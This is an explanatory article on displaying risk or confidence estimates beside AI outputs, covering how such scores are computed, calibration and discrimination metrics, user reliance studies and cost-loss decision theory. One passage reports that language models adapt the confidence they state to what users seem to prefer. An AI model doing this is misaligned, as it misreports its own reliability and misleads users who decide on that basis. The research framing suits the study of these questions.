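# Showing users the estimated risk of AI outputs when they decide whether to act on them

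## What a displayed risk estimate is and how it is produced

A displayed risk estimate is a number, label or phrase shown beside a particular AI output that gives its chance or level of error or harm. Designers often show a confidence score instead, which gives the chance that the output is correct. The display is meant to help users decide whether to accept, check, change or reject the output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so the text alone gives readers little evidence of whether an answer is correct.

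Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can drink grapefruit juice with a new medicine. The chatbot says yes and displays "70% likely correct" beside its answer. She can drink the juice, check the medicine's leaflet, or disregard the answer. If the estimate is accurate, about three in ten answers marked this way are wrong. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much a mistake could harm her and how hard it is to check the leaflet. But the estimate is useful to her only if it applies to this particular answer and was produced by a sound method.

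### One output, and one kind of risk

Most chat products already warn users that the system can make mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, call these warnings ubiquitous and observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway. The warning is the same under every answer, so it cannot help users identify which answers need checking. General advice, such as the suggestion in Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* to treat AI output as a draft, has the same limit.

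An overall accuracy figure is more informative, but it doesn't measure the risk of any single answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 336 trivia questions, and the model got 63% of them right. That figure depends on the questions as well as the model. The researchers had picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, and a different mix would have changed the result.

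A correct output can also cause harm. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out actions as well as writing text, can propose a command that does exactly what the user wanted and still permanently destroys files. In version 1.120 of its code editor, Visual Studio Code (2026), Microsoft added an experimental risk badge to the prompts that ask a user to approve a terminal command (a typed instruction to the computer). A green "Safe" badge is for commands that only read files or print output. An orange "Caution" badge is for commands that change the workspace, install software packages or send data over the network. A red "Review carefully" badge is for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting files outside the workspace. The badge does not show whether the command is the right one for the task.

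In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Lin, Lan and colleagues also distinguish the chance of an error from its consequences. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but sending an email to the wrong recipient may not be. Both actions could have the same chance of being a mistake, and a display showing only that chance would make them look equally risky.

### Where the number comes from

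A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A developer with access to these probabilities can average them over the whole answer, and *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a common way of doing so, the geometric mean. For an answer of m tokens with probabilities ℓ₁ to ℓₘ:

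confidence = exp[(ln ℓ₁ + … + ln ℓₘ) / m]

If the three tokens in an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. The patient's display might round this to 70%.

The probability a model assigns to its answer measures how predictable the wording is. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which all give the same answer but divide the probability among them. A model can therefore look unsure of a fact when only the phrasing is uncertain. It can also look sure of a popular misconception, because the misconception is very predictable text. Longer answers tend to score lower because they contain more improbable tokens, and averaging over tokens only partly corrects for this.

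Some methods avoid the phrasing problem. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short free answers they used P(True), a method that gives the model the question and its own proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". For example, if the two words have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.24, the score is 0.56 / 0.80, or 70%. The version in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also counts variants of each word, such as capitalised ones. P(True) concerns the content of the answer rather than its wording, but the same model that made any mistake also has to judge it.

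Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, so a developer may ask the model for a percentage instead, which takes almost no extra computation. But the model generates "70%" the same way it generates the rest of its text. Lin and colleagues point out that such numbers can be right on average over many answers without reflecting how the model produced a particular answer, and that models adapt what they report to what the user seems to prefer.

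A model's reported confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) held fixed the answers of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, to 99 trivia questions and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. The test was small, but a product whose label turned green at 80% would have changed the label's colour on those answers for no reason a user could have guessed.

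Stated confidence seems to be much more informative for some models than for others. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that found it well calibrated and others that found it too high. In Meyer and colleagues' test, it separated right answers from wrong ones well. Small models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better than chance, so the models contained at least some relevant information that their stated confidence did not reflect. A developer needs access to the model's internals to use such a classifier.

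Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are "yes, you can drink it", the agreement score is 70%. For longer answers, the developer first has to group the samples by meaning, and each extra sample adds to the cost. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. Meyer and colleagues drew three further answers for each question. All three matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Seventeen errors are too few to estimate how often this happens.

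Agreement is even harder to define for actions. Lin and colleagues note that two differently written database queries can return the same result. Repeating an identical call to an outside service can also return a different result if something has changed between the calls.

Finally, a developer can have a separate model grade the output. The grade is that model's judgment based on the evidence it has, and it will miss any error that both models share. Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet label 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek as supported, contradicted or undecided, using the Wikipedia article on the person each claim was about. They then checked by hand the 20 claims that Sonnet had labelled contradicted, and overturned 15 of the labels.

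The grader used by Steyvers and colleagues did far better, agreeing with human scorers on 97% of the 336 trivia answers, but it was given the correct answer to each question. No correct answer is available when a user is deciding whether to act on an output, so the 97% is a poor guide to how well a grader would do if it were used to produce a displayed risk estimate.

### What the user sees

*U-Lens* (2026) divides displays of uncertainty into numerical, graphical and verbal. Villavicencio and colleagues built several displays for the same set of medical answers. One was a horizontal bar for the whole answer, with a red segment that grew with the uncertainty. Another was a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score on each part. A third shaded the background of each word red, darker where the word's probability was lower. Users could hover over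 a word to see its exact value, or set a threshold to see only the words above it.

These designs differ in the source of their estimates as well as in how they look. The bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence, while the shading used token probabilities. The researchers argue that each level of detail calls for its own method, which is a fair description of current practice. But a difference in how users respond could then come from the form of the display or from the estimate behind it.

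A label such as high, medium or low is easier to read than a percentage but gives less information. Someone has to choose the cut-offs, and estimates of 51% and 69% may get the same label.

Hedged sentences work in a similar way. Steyvers and colleagues had models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and proposed using two thresholds to match the phrase to the model's internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a finer scale, in which "almost certain" stands for about 0.92, "likely" for 0.71, "probable" for 0.68 and "unlikely" for 0.21. On that scale, the patient's answer would read "you can likely drink it". Such wording suits conversation because people do not normally end a question with a request for a confidence score, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) observes. But models use few hedges unprompted, according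 to the research that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews, so product designers have to build in hedges that track the risk.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if the stated chance agrees with the observed frequency: of the answers marked 80%, about 80% are correct. With c for the score and Y = 1 for a correct answer, the condition is Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the score takes. Nobody can test this on one answer. The grapefruit answer is either right or wrong, and a mark of 70% is compatible with both. Researchers therefore collect many answers, sort them into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

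ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the total number of answers, and nₘ is the number in bin m. Within that bin, accₘ is the share of answers that are correct, and confₘ is the average stated confidence. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 20 questions and gets 14 right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
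| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% | | 1.00 | ECE = 0.075 |

The marks are off by 7.5 percentage points on average. If they were all replaced with "70%", the 20 answers would fall into a single bin. Since 14 of them are correct, the bin's accuracy would match the mark and the ECE would be zero. The new marks would be perfectly calibrated, but a user who saw one would learn nothing about the case in front of her beyond the model's overall accuracy. With the original marks, she could see that a 60% answer needs checking more than a 90% answer does, even though their ECE is worse.

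The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct outputs from wrong ones regardless of the scores' average level. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 14 × 6 = 84 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 54 of them and 21 are ties, so the AUC is (54 + 10.5) / 84, or about 0.77. For the constant score, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. The internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78.

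The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The varied marks score 0.1775 and the constant ones 0.21, so the Brier score ranks the varied marks as better, the reverse of ECE's ranking.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A developer can fit a correction using answers already known to be right or wrong. In the example, the correction would relabel 70% as 60% and 60% as 40%, which would reduce the ECE to zero. This kind of relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged and cannot make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correction also works only for questions like those it was fitted on.

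Measurements of calibration also have weaknesses. Lin and colleagues note that ECE changes with the number and width of the bins, sometimes enough to change how the compared methods rank. ECE also depends on correct marking, because a confident right answer marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the automatic scoring at first marked several right answers wrong because they did not match the reference text.

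When an AI agent carries out a task, a risk estimate can refer to the next step or to the whole task. Even well-calibrated estimates for each step don't determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. If every step has an independent 99% chance of success, ten steps in a row succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. But real steps are rarely independent, and Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this matters. Suppose the same toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds. An estimate of 50% is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, however, the whole task succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never does.

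### Trust and reliance

So far everything has concerned the estimate. What it does to the user is a separate matter, and there researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on an AI output. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the actual reliability of the system or the output. Overreliance is accepting outputs that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting outputs that are correct. (Some papers call these misuse and disuse.)

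Experimenters often measure trust with questionnaires. Asking people for a probability is more precise, and their answers can be evaluated with the same formulas as a model's scores. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People's judgments had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, well below those of the models' internal confidence and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

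Reliance is harder to measure, because a user who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed it or may have known the answer anyway. Many experiments therefore use a judge-advisor design, which comes from studies of human advice. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, with or without a confidence score, and then answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when only the participant or only the AI is right at the start.

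| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Changed to the AI's | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Changed to the AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |

Suppose a participant answers 20 yes-or-no questions and at first disagrees with the AI on ten. The AI is right on six of these and the participant on four. She switches to the AI's answer on five of the six and on three of the four. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's advice, which here is 8 out of 10. Two other ratios are needed to show whether she switched in the right places. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice she took, 5 out of 6, and relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice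 she resisted, 1 out of 4. She follows the AI nearly as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. A useful confidence score would raise her relative self-reliance without lowering her relative AI reliance.

Papers use different names for the same behavior, which makes their results harder to compare than they look. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares naming schemes and shows that a participant who starts out wrong and switches to correct advice displays "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The table above also leaves out a case that matters in practice, in which a user starts out wrong and wrong advice confirms her answer. She has also accepted a wrong output, but she isn't counted because she already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch.

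Researchers can also use the first answer as a record of what the person knew before seeing the advice, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does. From that record, they can work out how well the best possible combination of human and AI would have done, and compare the actual decisions with that. Asking for a first answer makes the study somewhat less realistic, because people who have just committed themselves to an answer may weigh advice differently from people who see the AI's answer first, as the patient did.

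The design also suits questions with a few fixed answers better than it suits a page of text or an agent's proposed action, where the user may have no first answer to give. Some researchers do not measure reliance and instead compare the accuracy of the final decisions with what people achieve alone, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as an outcome-oriented approach. Others measure verification, meaning whether people check an output against something other than the AI before acting on it. Villavicencio and colleagues gave participants a web search tool and links beside each medical answer, and recorded who used them.

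## When a displayed estimate should help: the decision theory

Checking an answer takes time, which is wasted if the answer was right. A risk estimate can help users pick out the answers that most need checking. How much it helps depends on how long a check takes, how much harm an error would do, and what the user would have done without the estimate.

### The checking threshold

Suppose a check costs v and always finds the error if there is one, while an error that nobody catches costs c. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong. Checking costs v either way. Accepting the answer unchecked costs c with probability p, which is p × c on average. Checking is therefore cheaper when

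p × c > v, or equivalently p > v/c.

If the patient with the grapefruit question needs two minutes to read the leaflet, and would give 1,000 minutes to avoid a harmful interaction, her threshold for reading it is a risk of 2/1,000, or 0.2%. She should read it whether the display shows "70% likely correct" or "99% likely correct", because the remaining risks, 30% and 1%, are both above her threshold.

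Weather forecasters have long used the same rule. A user can pay C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss of L, and should pay when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces this cost-loss model to work published in 1952 and 1977.

### A worked example

A user receives 100 answers. Checking an answer takes 5 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 60, so her threshold for checking is an error probability of 5/60, or 8.3%. Eighty of the answers come from a group that is 95% reliable and 20 from a group that is 40% reliable, so on average the first group contains 4 errors and the second 12.

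| What the user does | Answers checked | Uncaught errors | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 16 | 960 |
| Follows an accurate display | 20 | 4 | 100 + 240 = 340 |
| Checks only the wrong answers | 16 | 0 | 80 |

The accurate display marks the first group 95% and the second 40%, which imply risks of 5% and 60%. The first risk is below the threshold and the second is far above it, so she accepts the 80 in the first group, checks the 20 in the second, and spends 340 minutes in all.

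Without a display, the user knows only the average error rate of 16%. That is above the 8.3% threshold, so she does best to check everything, which takes 500 minutes. The accurate display saves her 160 of those minutes. If the display instead marks every answer as 95% likely to be correct and she believes it, she accepts everything and loses 960 minutes, 460 more than with no display.

Forecasters express such comparisons as relative economic value. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) defines it as the saving from using a forecast instead of the base rate alone, divided by the saving from perfect foresight. The accurate display scores (500 − 340) / (500 − 80), or 0.38, and the display that always shows 95% scores −1.10. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) explains that a negative value means following the forecast costs more than the best strategy that ignores it.

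If the user does not know the average error rate and would accept every output without a display, the accurate display saves her 620 minutes and the misleading one leaves her no worse off. The same display can therefore look more or less useful in an experiment, depending on what the participants who don't see it know about the system.

Whether the display helps also depends on the user's threshold. Someone whose threshold is below 5% should check both groups, and someone whose threshold is above 60% should accept both, so the display changes neither person's decision. But an accurate display that separates the groups can't make a user worse off on average if she follows the rule. This follows from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) applies to probability judgments. If two sets of judgments are both calibrated and one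 spreads the other's probabilities further apart around the same averages, every decision-maker does at least as well with the more spread-out set. The marks of 95% and 40% spread out a constant 84% in this way.

An inaccurate display does no harm here as long as each mark stays on the right side of the threshold. With marks of 99% and 80%, both too high, the user would still check only the 20 doubtful answers. With marks of 97% and 93%, she would accept everything. She could still get the full saving if she learned that answers marked 93% are often wrong and checked those. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes the same point about weather: a user who compares an unreliable probability directly with her cost ratio takes it "at face value", when she should adjust her threshold. No adjustment helps with the display that always shows 95%, because it has no discrimination.

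With a threshold of 8.3%, small differences near 92% confidence also matter. Suppose a developer has two estimates that an answer is correct, 95% from the model and 80% from a separate grader. Their average is 87.5%, so she should check the answer. Multiplying their odds gives 98.7%, so she should accept it. Multiplying the odds is correct if the two estimates use independent evidence and both start from even odds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) warn in *Every pooling rule has its world* that different formulas can lead to the same decisions at a cut-off of 50% while giving very different probabilities. Testing accuracy at that cut-off would therefore miss a difference that matters to this developer.

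### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that a check finds every error, that every error wastes the same amount of time, that the user knows this amount and how long a check takes, and that she believes the estimate she sees. If a check finds only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 16.7%, just above the average error rate of 16%. Without a display, the user should then accept everything and lose 960 minutes to errors, because checking everything would take 980 minutes, 500 for the checks and 480 for the eight errors they miss.

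With the accurate display, she still checks the 20 doubtful answers. She catches six of their 12 errors, and her total is 700 minutes. The display now saves her 260 minutes, compared with 160 when checks were perfect. In this example, the display helps more when checks are poor because checking every answer would then take more time than it saves.

Users can also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which V minutes of checking will find an existing error with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Repairing an error that is found takes R minutes, and missing one loses c minutes. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate q exceeds the threshold q* = κ/(c − R), and the best checking time is then κ ln(q/q*). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

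In this model, if the user knows the AI's true error rate, about 0.85% of the answers she passes on contain an error. This holds whether the AI is wrong 5% or 20% of the time, because she spends less time checking a more reliable AI. A better AI therefore saves her time but does not improve the finished work until it is good enough not to need checking.

The model also implies that underestimating risk loses more time than overestimating it by the same factor. With the same costs, a user who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does loses 33.5 minutes per task, provided some checking would still be worthwhile at that lower rate. A user who believes it errs ten times more often loses about 7 minutes. A display that overestimates risk would therefore be safer than one that underestimates it, although the exact figures depend on the assumed search curve.

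Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer whose instructions stated the costs. The reviewer switched abruptly between checking everything and checking nothing near the break-even point, where the model predicts a gradual change. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This result supports the general direction of the model's prediction, but it is weak evidence about people, who rarely have their costs written out.

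The simple rule also leaves out rejection. Suppose the user can discard an answer unchecked, and discarding a correct one wastes 20 minutes. Rejection then wastes 20 × (1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than the five minutes a check takes once p exceeds 75%. She should accept below 8.3%, check between 8.3% and 75%, and reject above that. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that two thresholds of this kind are optimal when a system has a score that is easy to compute and can accept, reject or run a stronger, more demanding check.

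The assumption that users believe the number is doubtful even when the number is right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The weight people give to a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

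with γ at about 0.71 for Americans. In the worked example, a mark of 95% would then feel like 86%. The perceived risk of 14% is above the threshold, so the user would check all 100 answers and gain nothing from an accurate display.

To correct for this, Nizri and colleagues changed the displayed numbers so that people would perceive a probability close to the true one. In their tests with rain forecasts and loan applications, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely after the change, while their reported trust stayed the same. The closer agreement is evidence of reliance, but does not by itself show that the decisions were better.

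### Rare harm and false warnings

An AI agent may propose thousands of harmless actions for every dangerous one. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 actions, the results on average are:

| | Dangerous | Safe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
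| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 warnings are right, or about 8%. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Safe actions are so common that even a small share of them outnumbers the dangerous ones. The detector's discrimination is excellent, with an AUC of about 0.95, but AUC does not depend on how common dangerous actions are. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either, because the detector is right about 99% of the time, while one that never gave a warning would be right 99.9% of the time.

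Catching 99% of dangerous actions would raise the share of true warnings only slightly, to 9%. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% of safe actions would instead raise it to 47%.

A detector whose warnings are mostly false can still be worth having. Suppose a check takes 1 minute and accepting a dangerous action loses the user 500 minutes, so checking is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.2%. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous, a user without the detector should accept everything, and over 100,000 actions she loses 50,000 minutes. With the detector, she spends 1,089 minutes checking the flagged actions and loses 5,000 to the ten dangerous actions it missed, a total of 6,089. The saving disappears if she stops reading the warnings, and the calculation doesn't account for any decline in her attention to them.

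The warnings would also be useless with the earlier time losses of 5 and 60 minutes. The threshold would be 8.33%, which is higher than the 8.26% risk when a warning appears, so the user should ignore every warning.

A calibrated display would show an 8% risk on a flagged action, whereas a label reading "dangerous" would be wrong 11 times out of 12. But the 8% is calibrated only while dangerous actions are as rare as they were in testing. If 1 action in 10 were dangerous, perhaps because someone was attacking the agent, 91% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when users should confirm the steps of an agent's task, recommends estimating each step's reliability from real use rather than from benchmark scores alone. Its model accounts only for users' time, and the paper suggests that future work consider mandatory checks on high-stakes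 actions, whatever the estimated accuracy.

Testing a claim of safety also takes many cases when errors are rare. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q requires checking about 3/q cases and finding no errors. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 cases.

### What the user has to add

In these examples, the user can check the AI's output against a source that has the right answer. Often she has only her own judgment, and a low confidence score is then a reason to rely on it instead of the AI. This helps only if she does better than the AI on the questions where the AI's confidence is low. Researchers call this complementary skill.

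In this version of the 100-answer example, the questions are open and have many possible answers. The AI gets 76 of the 80 easier questions and 8 of the 20 doubtful ones right, for a total of 84. Two users would each get 70 right alone. Both see the same accurate display, keep the AI's answer where it shows 95%, and substitute their own where it shows 40%.

| | Right alone, easier questions | Right alone, doubtful questions | Right with the display |
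|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 76 + 14 = 90 |
| Second user | 63 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 76 + 7 = 83 |

The first user gets six more answers right than the AI. The second finds the same questions hard as the AI does, and gets one fewer right than if she had accepted all its answers. Both have calibrated trust, since they trust the AI more where it is more reliable. An accurate estimate can therefore make users' beliefs match the AI's reliability without improving their final answers. Nizri and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and co-workers, confidence scores helped calibrate trust, but better joint decisions also required people to have knowledge that could make up for the model's errors.

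### Why calibration may not be enough

Even a user with knowledge of her own may be unable to combine it well with a calibrated score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that the score also has to fit the user's own confidence. They were partly motivated by a finding that people sometimes make better decisions with uncalibrated scores than with calibrated ones.

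The model has two possible outcomes and two possible decisions. For example, a patient either would or would not benefit from a treatment, and the doctor either gives it or does not. The right decision always gives a better result than the wrong one. Before seeing the AI's score, the doctor forms her own confidence that the patient would benefit, on a scale with a few ordered levels. She then uses both her confidence and the AI's score to try to get the best average result. Both measure confidence that the patient would benefit, not confidence that someone's prediction is correct.

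The crucial assumption is that a rational doctor who would treat a patient at given levels of her own confidence and the AI's would also treat a patient for whom both were at least as high, other things being equal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such a decision rule monotone. They proved that in infinitely many situations no monotone rule makes the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence is informative.

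Their proof begins with a small example that can be illustrated with numbers. Six kinds of patient are equally common. Each cell gives the share of patients who would benefit, and a dash marks a combination that never occurs.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated. In the 40% column, for instance, the share of patients who benefit averages (20 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 40% across the three groups. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the share who benefit rises from 20% at low confidence to 50% at medium and 60% at high. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should treat every group in which more than half would benefit.

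In the 50% column, she should treat the patients about whom she has medium confidence and leave untreated those about whom she has high confidence. No monotone rule allows this, so every monotone rule gives the wrong decision for at least one of these groups and can't be optimal. Calibration guarantees that the 50% estimate is right on average across the two groups, but not that it is right for either one.

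In this example, the AI alone and the doctor alone each make the right decision 60% of the time. The best monotone rule is right 70% of the time, and a rule that follows the table without having to be monotone is right 80% of the time. The example is artificial, but similar conflicts can occur even when the AI gives the exact probability given everything it can observe, because the doctor may have information that the AI lacks.

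Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls when both confidences rise. With H for the user's confidence and B for the AI's, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

If the alignment condition holds, the cases that call for action fill the high side of the table without gaps, so a monotone rule can pick out exactly those cases. Small violations cause a limited loss. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the best monotone rule scores at most 2.5α below the optimum, where α is the alignment error. The theorem guarantees that a good rule exists, but users may not find it.

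One way to obtain alignment is to calibrate the AI's score separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the table, the display would then show 20% or 80%, depending on the cell, and the doctor could follow it. But she would have to state her confidence before seeing the score, and the developer would need outcome data for every confidence level.

### Tests of the alignment result

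Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first examined existing data from 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and incomes with AI advice. The advice improved people's discrimination on all four tasks. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city photographs, the task with the best alignment. On the paintings, people scored an AUC of 0.73 alone and 0.82 with advice, while the AI alone scored 0.87. The pattern fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment.

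Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran a controlled experiment, published as *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Of the 703 people they recruited, 302 supplied calibration data and the rest formed four groups of about 100. In each of 24 rounds, a participant in these groups saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black, saw the AI's probability of red, and could then revise the guess. The AI was calibrated by design in the first three groups.

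The experimenters varied alignment through the cards they showed. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's probability implied, participants tended to see extra black cards, and when it had fewer, they tended to see extra red ones. This group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three (0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090) but the worst results. In rounds that began with the less likely color, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended on the more likely color at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

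The difference is large, but the theorem may explain little of it. The best accuracy a monotone rule could have reached was almost the same in every group. Changing the cards also changed what participants knew, and the researchers could only partly correct for this by comparing rounds with similar first guesses.

The fourth group provides a cleaner test because its participants saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group's but were shown a multicalibrated score. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants chose the more likely color about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong in rounds that began with the better guess and weak in the others. Better alignment can therefore improve decisions, though adjusting the score alone produced only a small gain.

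Alignment may also make a good rule easier to learn. In the card game, four levels of personal confidence and 13 AI scores give 52 combinations. Without alignment, a user might have to learn the right decision for each one. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that with perfect alignment she needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss from learning over T decisions can grow at least as fast as √(52 × T) in the worst case without alignment, but no faster than √(4 × T × log T) with alignment. When they ran learning algorithms on recorded human data, those that used cut-offs learned faster in every case except the income task. Whether people learn this way is still untested.

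The theory uses the confidence a user has before she sees the AI's score, but that confidence may change with repeated use. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studies how people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays, and warns that poorly calibrated self-confidence could make it harder for them to judge when to rely on themselves. A score fitted to a user's initial confidence could then fit less well later. If her confidence came to merely copy the AI's, it would no longer help her identify cases where she knows better.

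## Earlier evidence from alarms, forecasts and security warnings

The calculations above assume that users notice a risk estimate, believe it and keep paying attention to it. Before chatbots came into wide use, researchers tested those assumptions in studies of pilots, weather forecasts, alarms, web browsers and phone apps. Most of these studies dealt with hazards that are easier to define than a wrong answer from a chatbot, and with systems whose error rates were measurable.

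### Estimates that change from case to case

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or suddenly lose lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied an automated aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

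The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. The study is the closest older precedent for a confidence score beside an AI answer, because it compares giving people an estimate for the case at hand with giving them an overall accuracy figure.

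The reversals limit the comparison. A pilot soon finds out whether the aircraft is recovering and can then try something else, so part of the benefit may have come from pilots watching the result more closely when confidence was low, rather than from better first choices. The patient with the grapefruit question gets no such feedback before she drinks the juice. The comparison is also limited because the participants were experienced professionals dealing with a single hazard.

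Weather researchers have tested people without such training. In Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), participants used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads, which is the cost-loss problem from the previous section. They made better decisions when the forecasts included uncertainty. When forecasts had larger errors, participants trusted them less and salted less often, but uncertainty information weakened this effect.

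One plausible reason is that a single-value forecast is easy to prove wrong. A forecast low of −1°C looks mistaken if the actual low is 1°C, whereas a forecast of a 60% chance of freezing allows for a mild night. Similarly, one wrong answer marked "70% likely correct" gives a user little reason to stop relying on the AI or on the estimate, even if the estimate is bad, so she could keep trusting a poor display for a long time.

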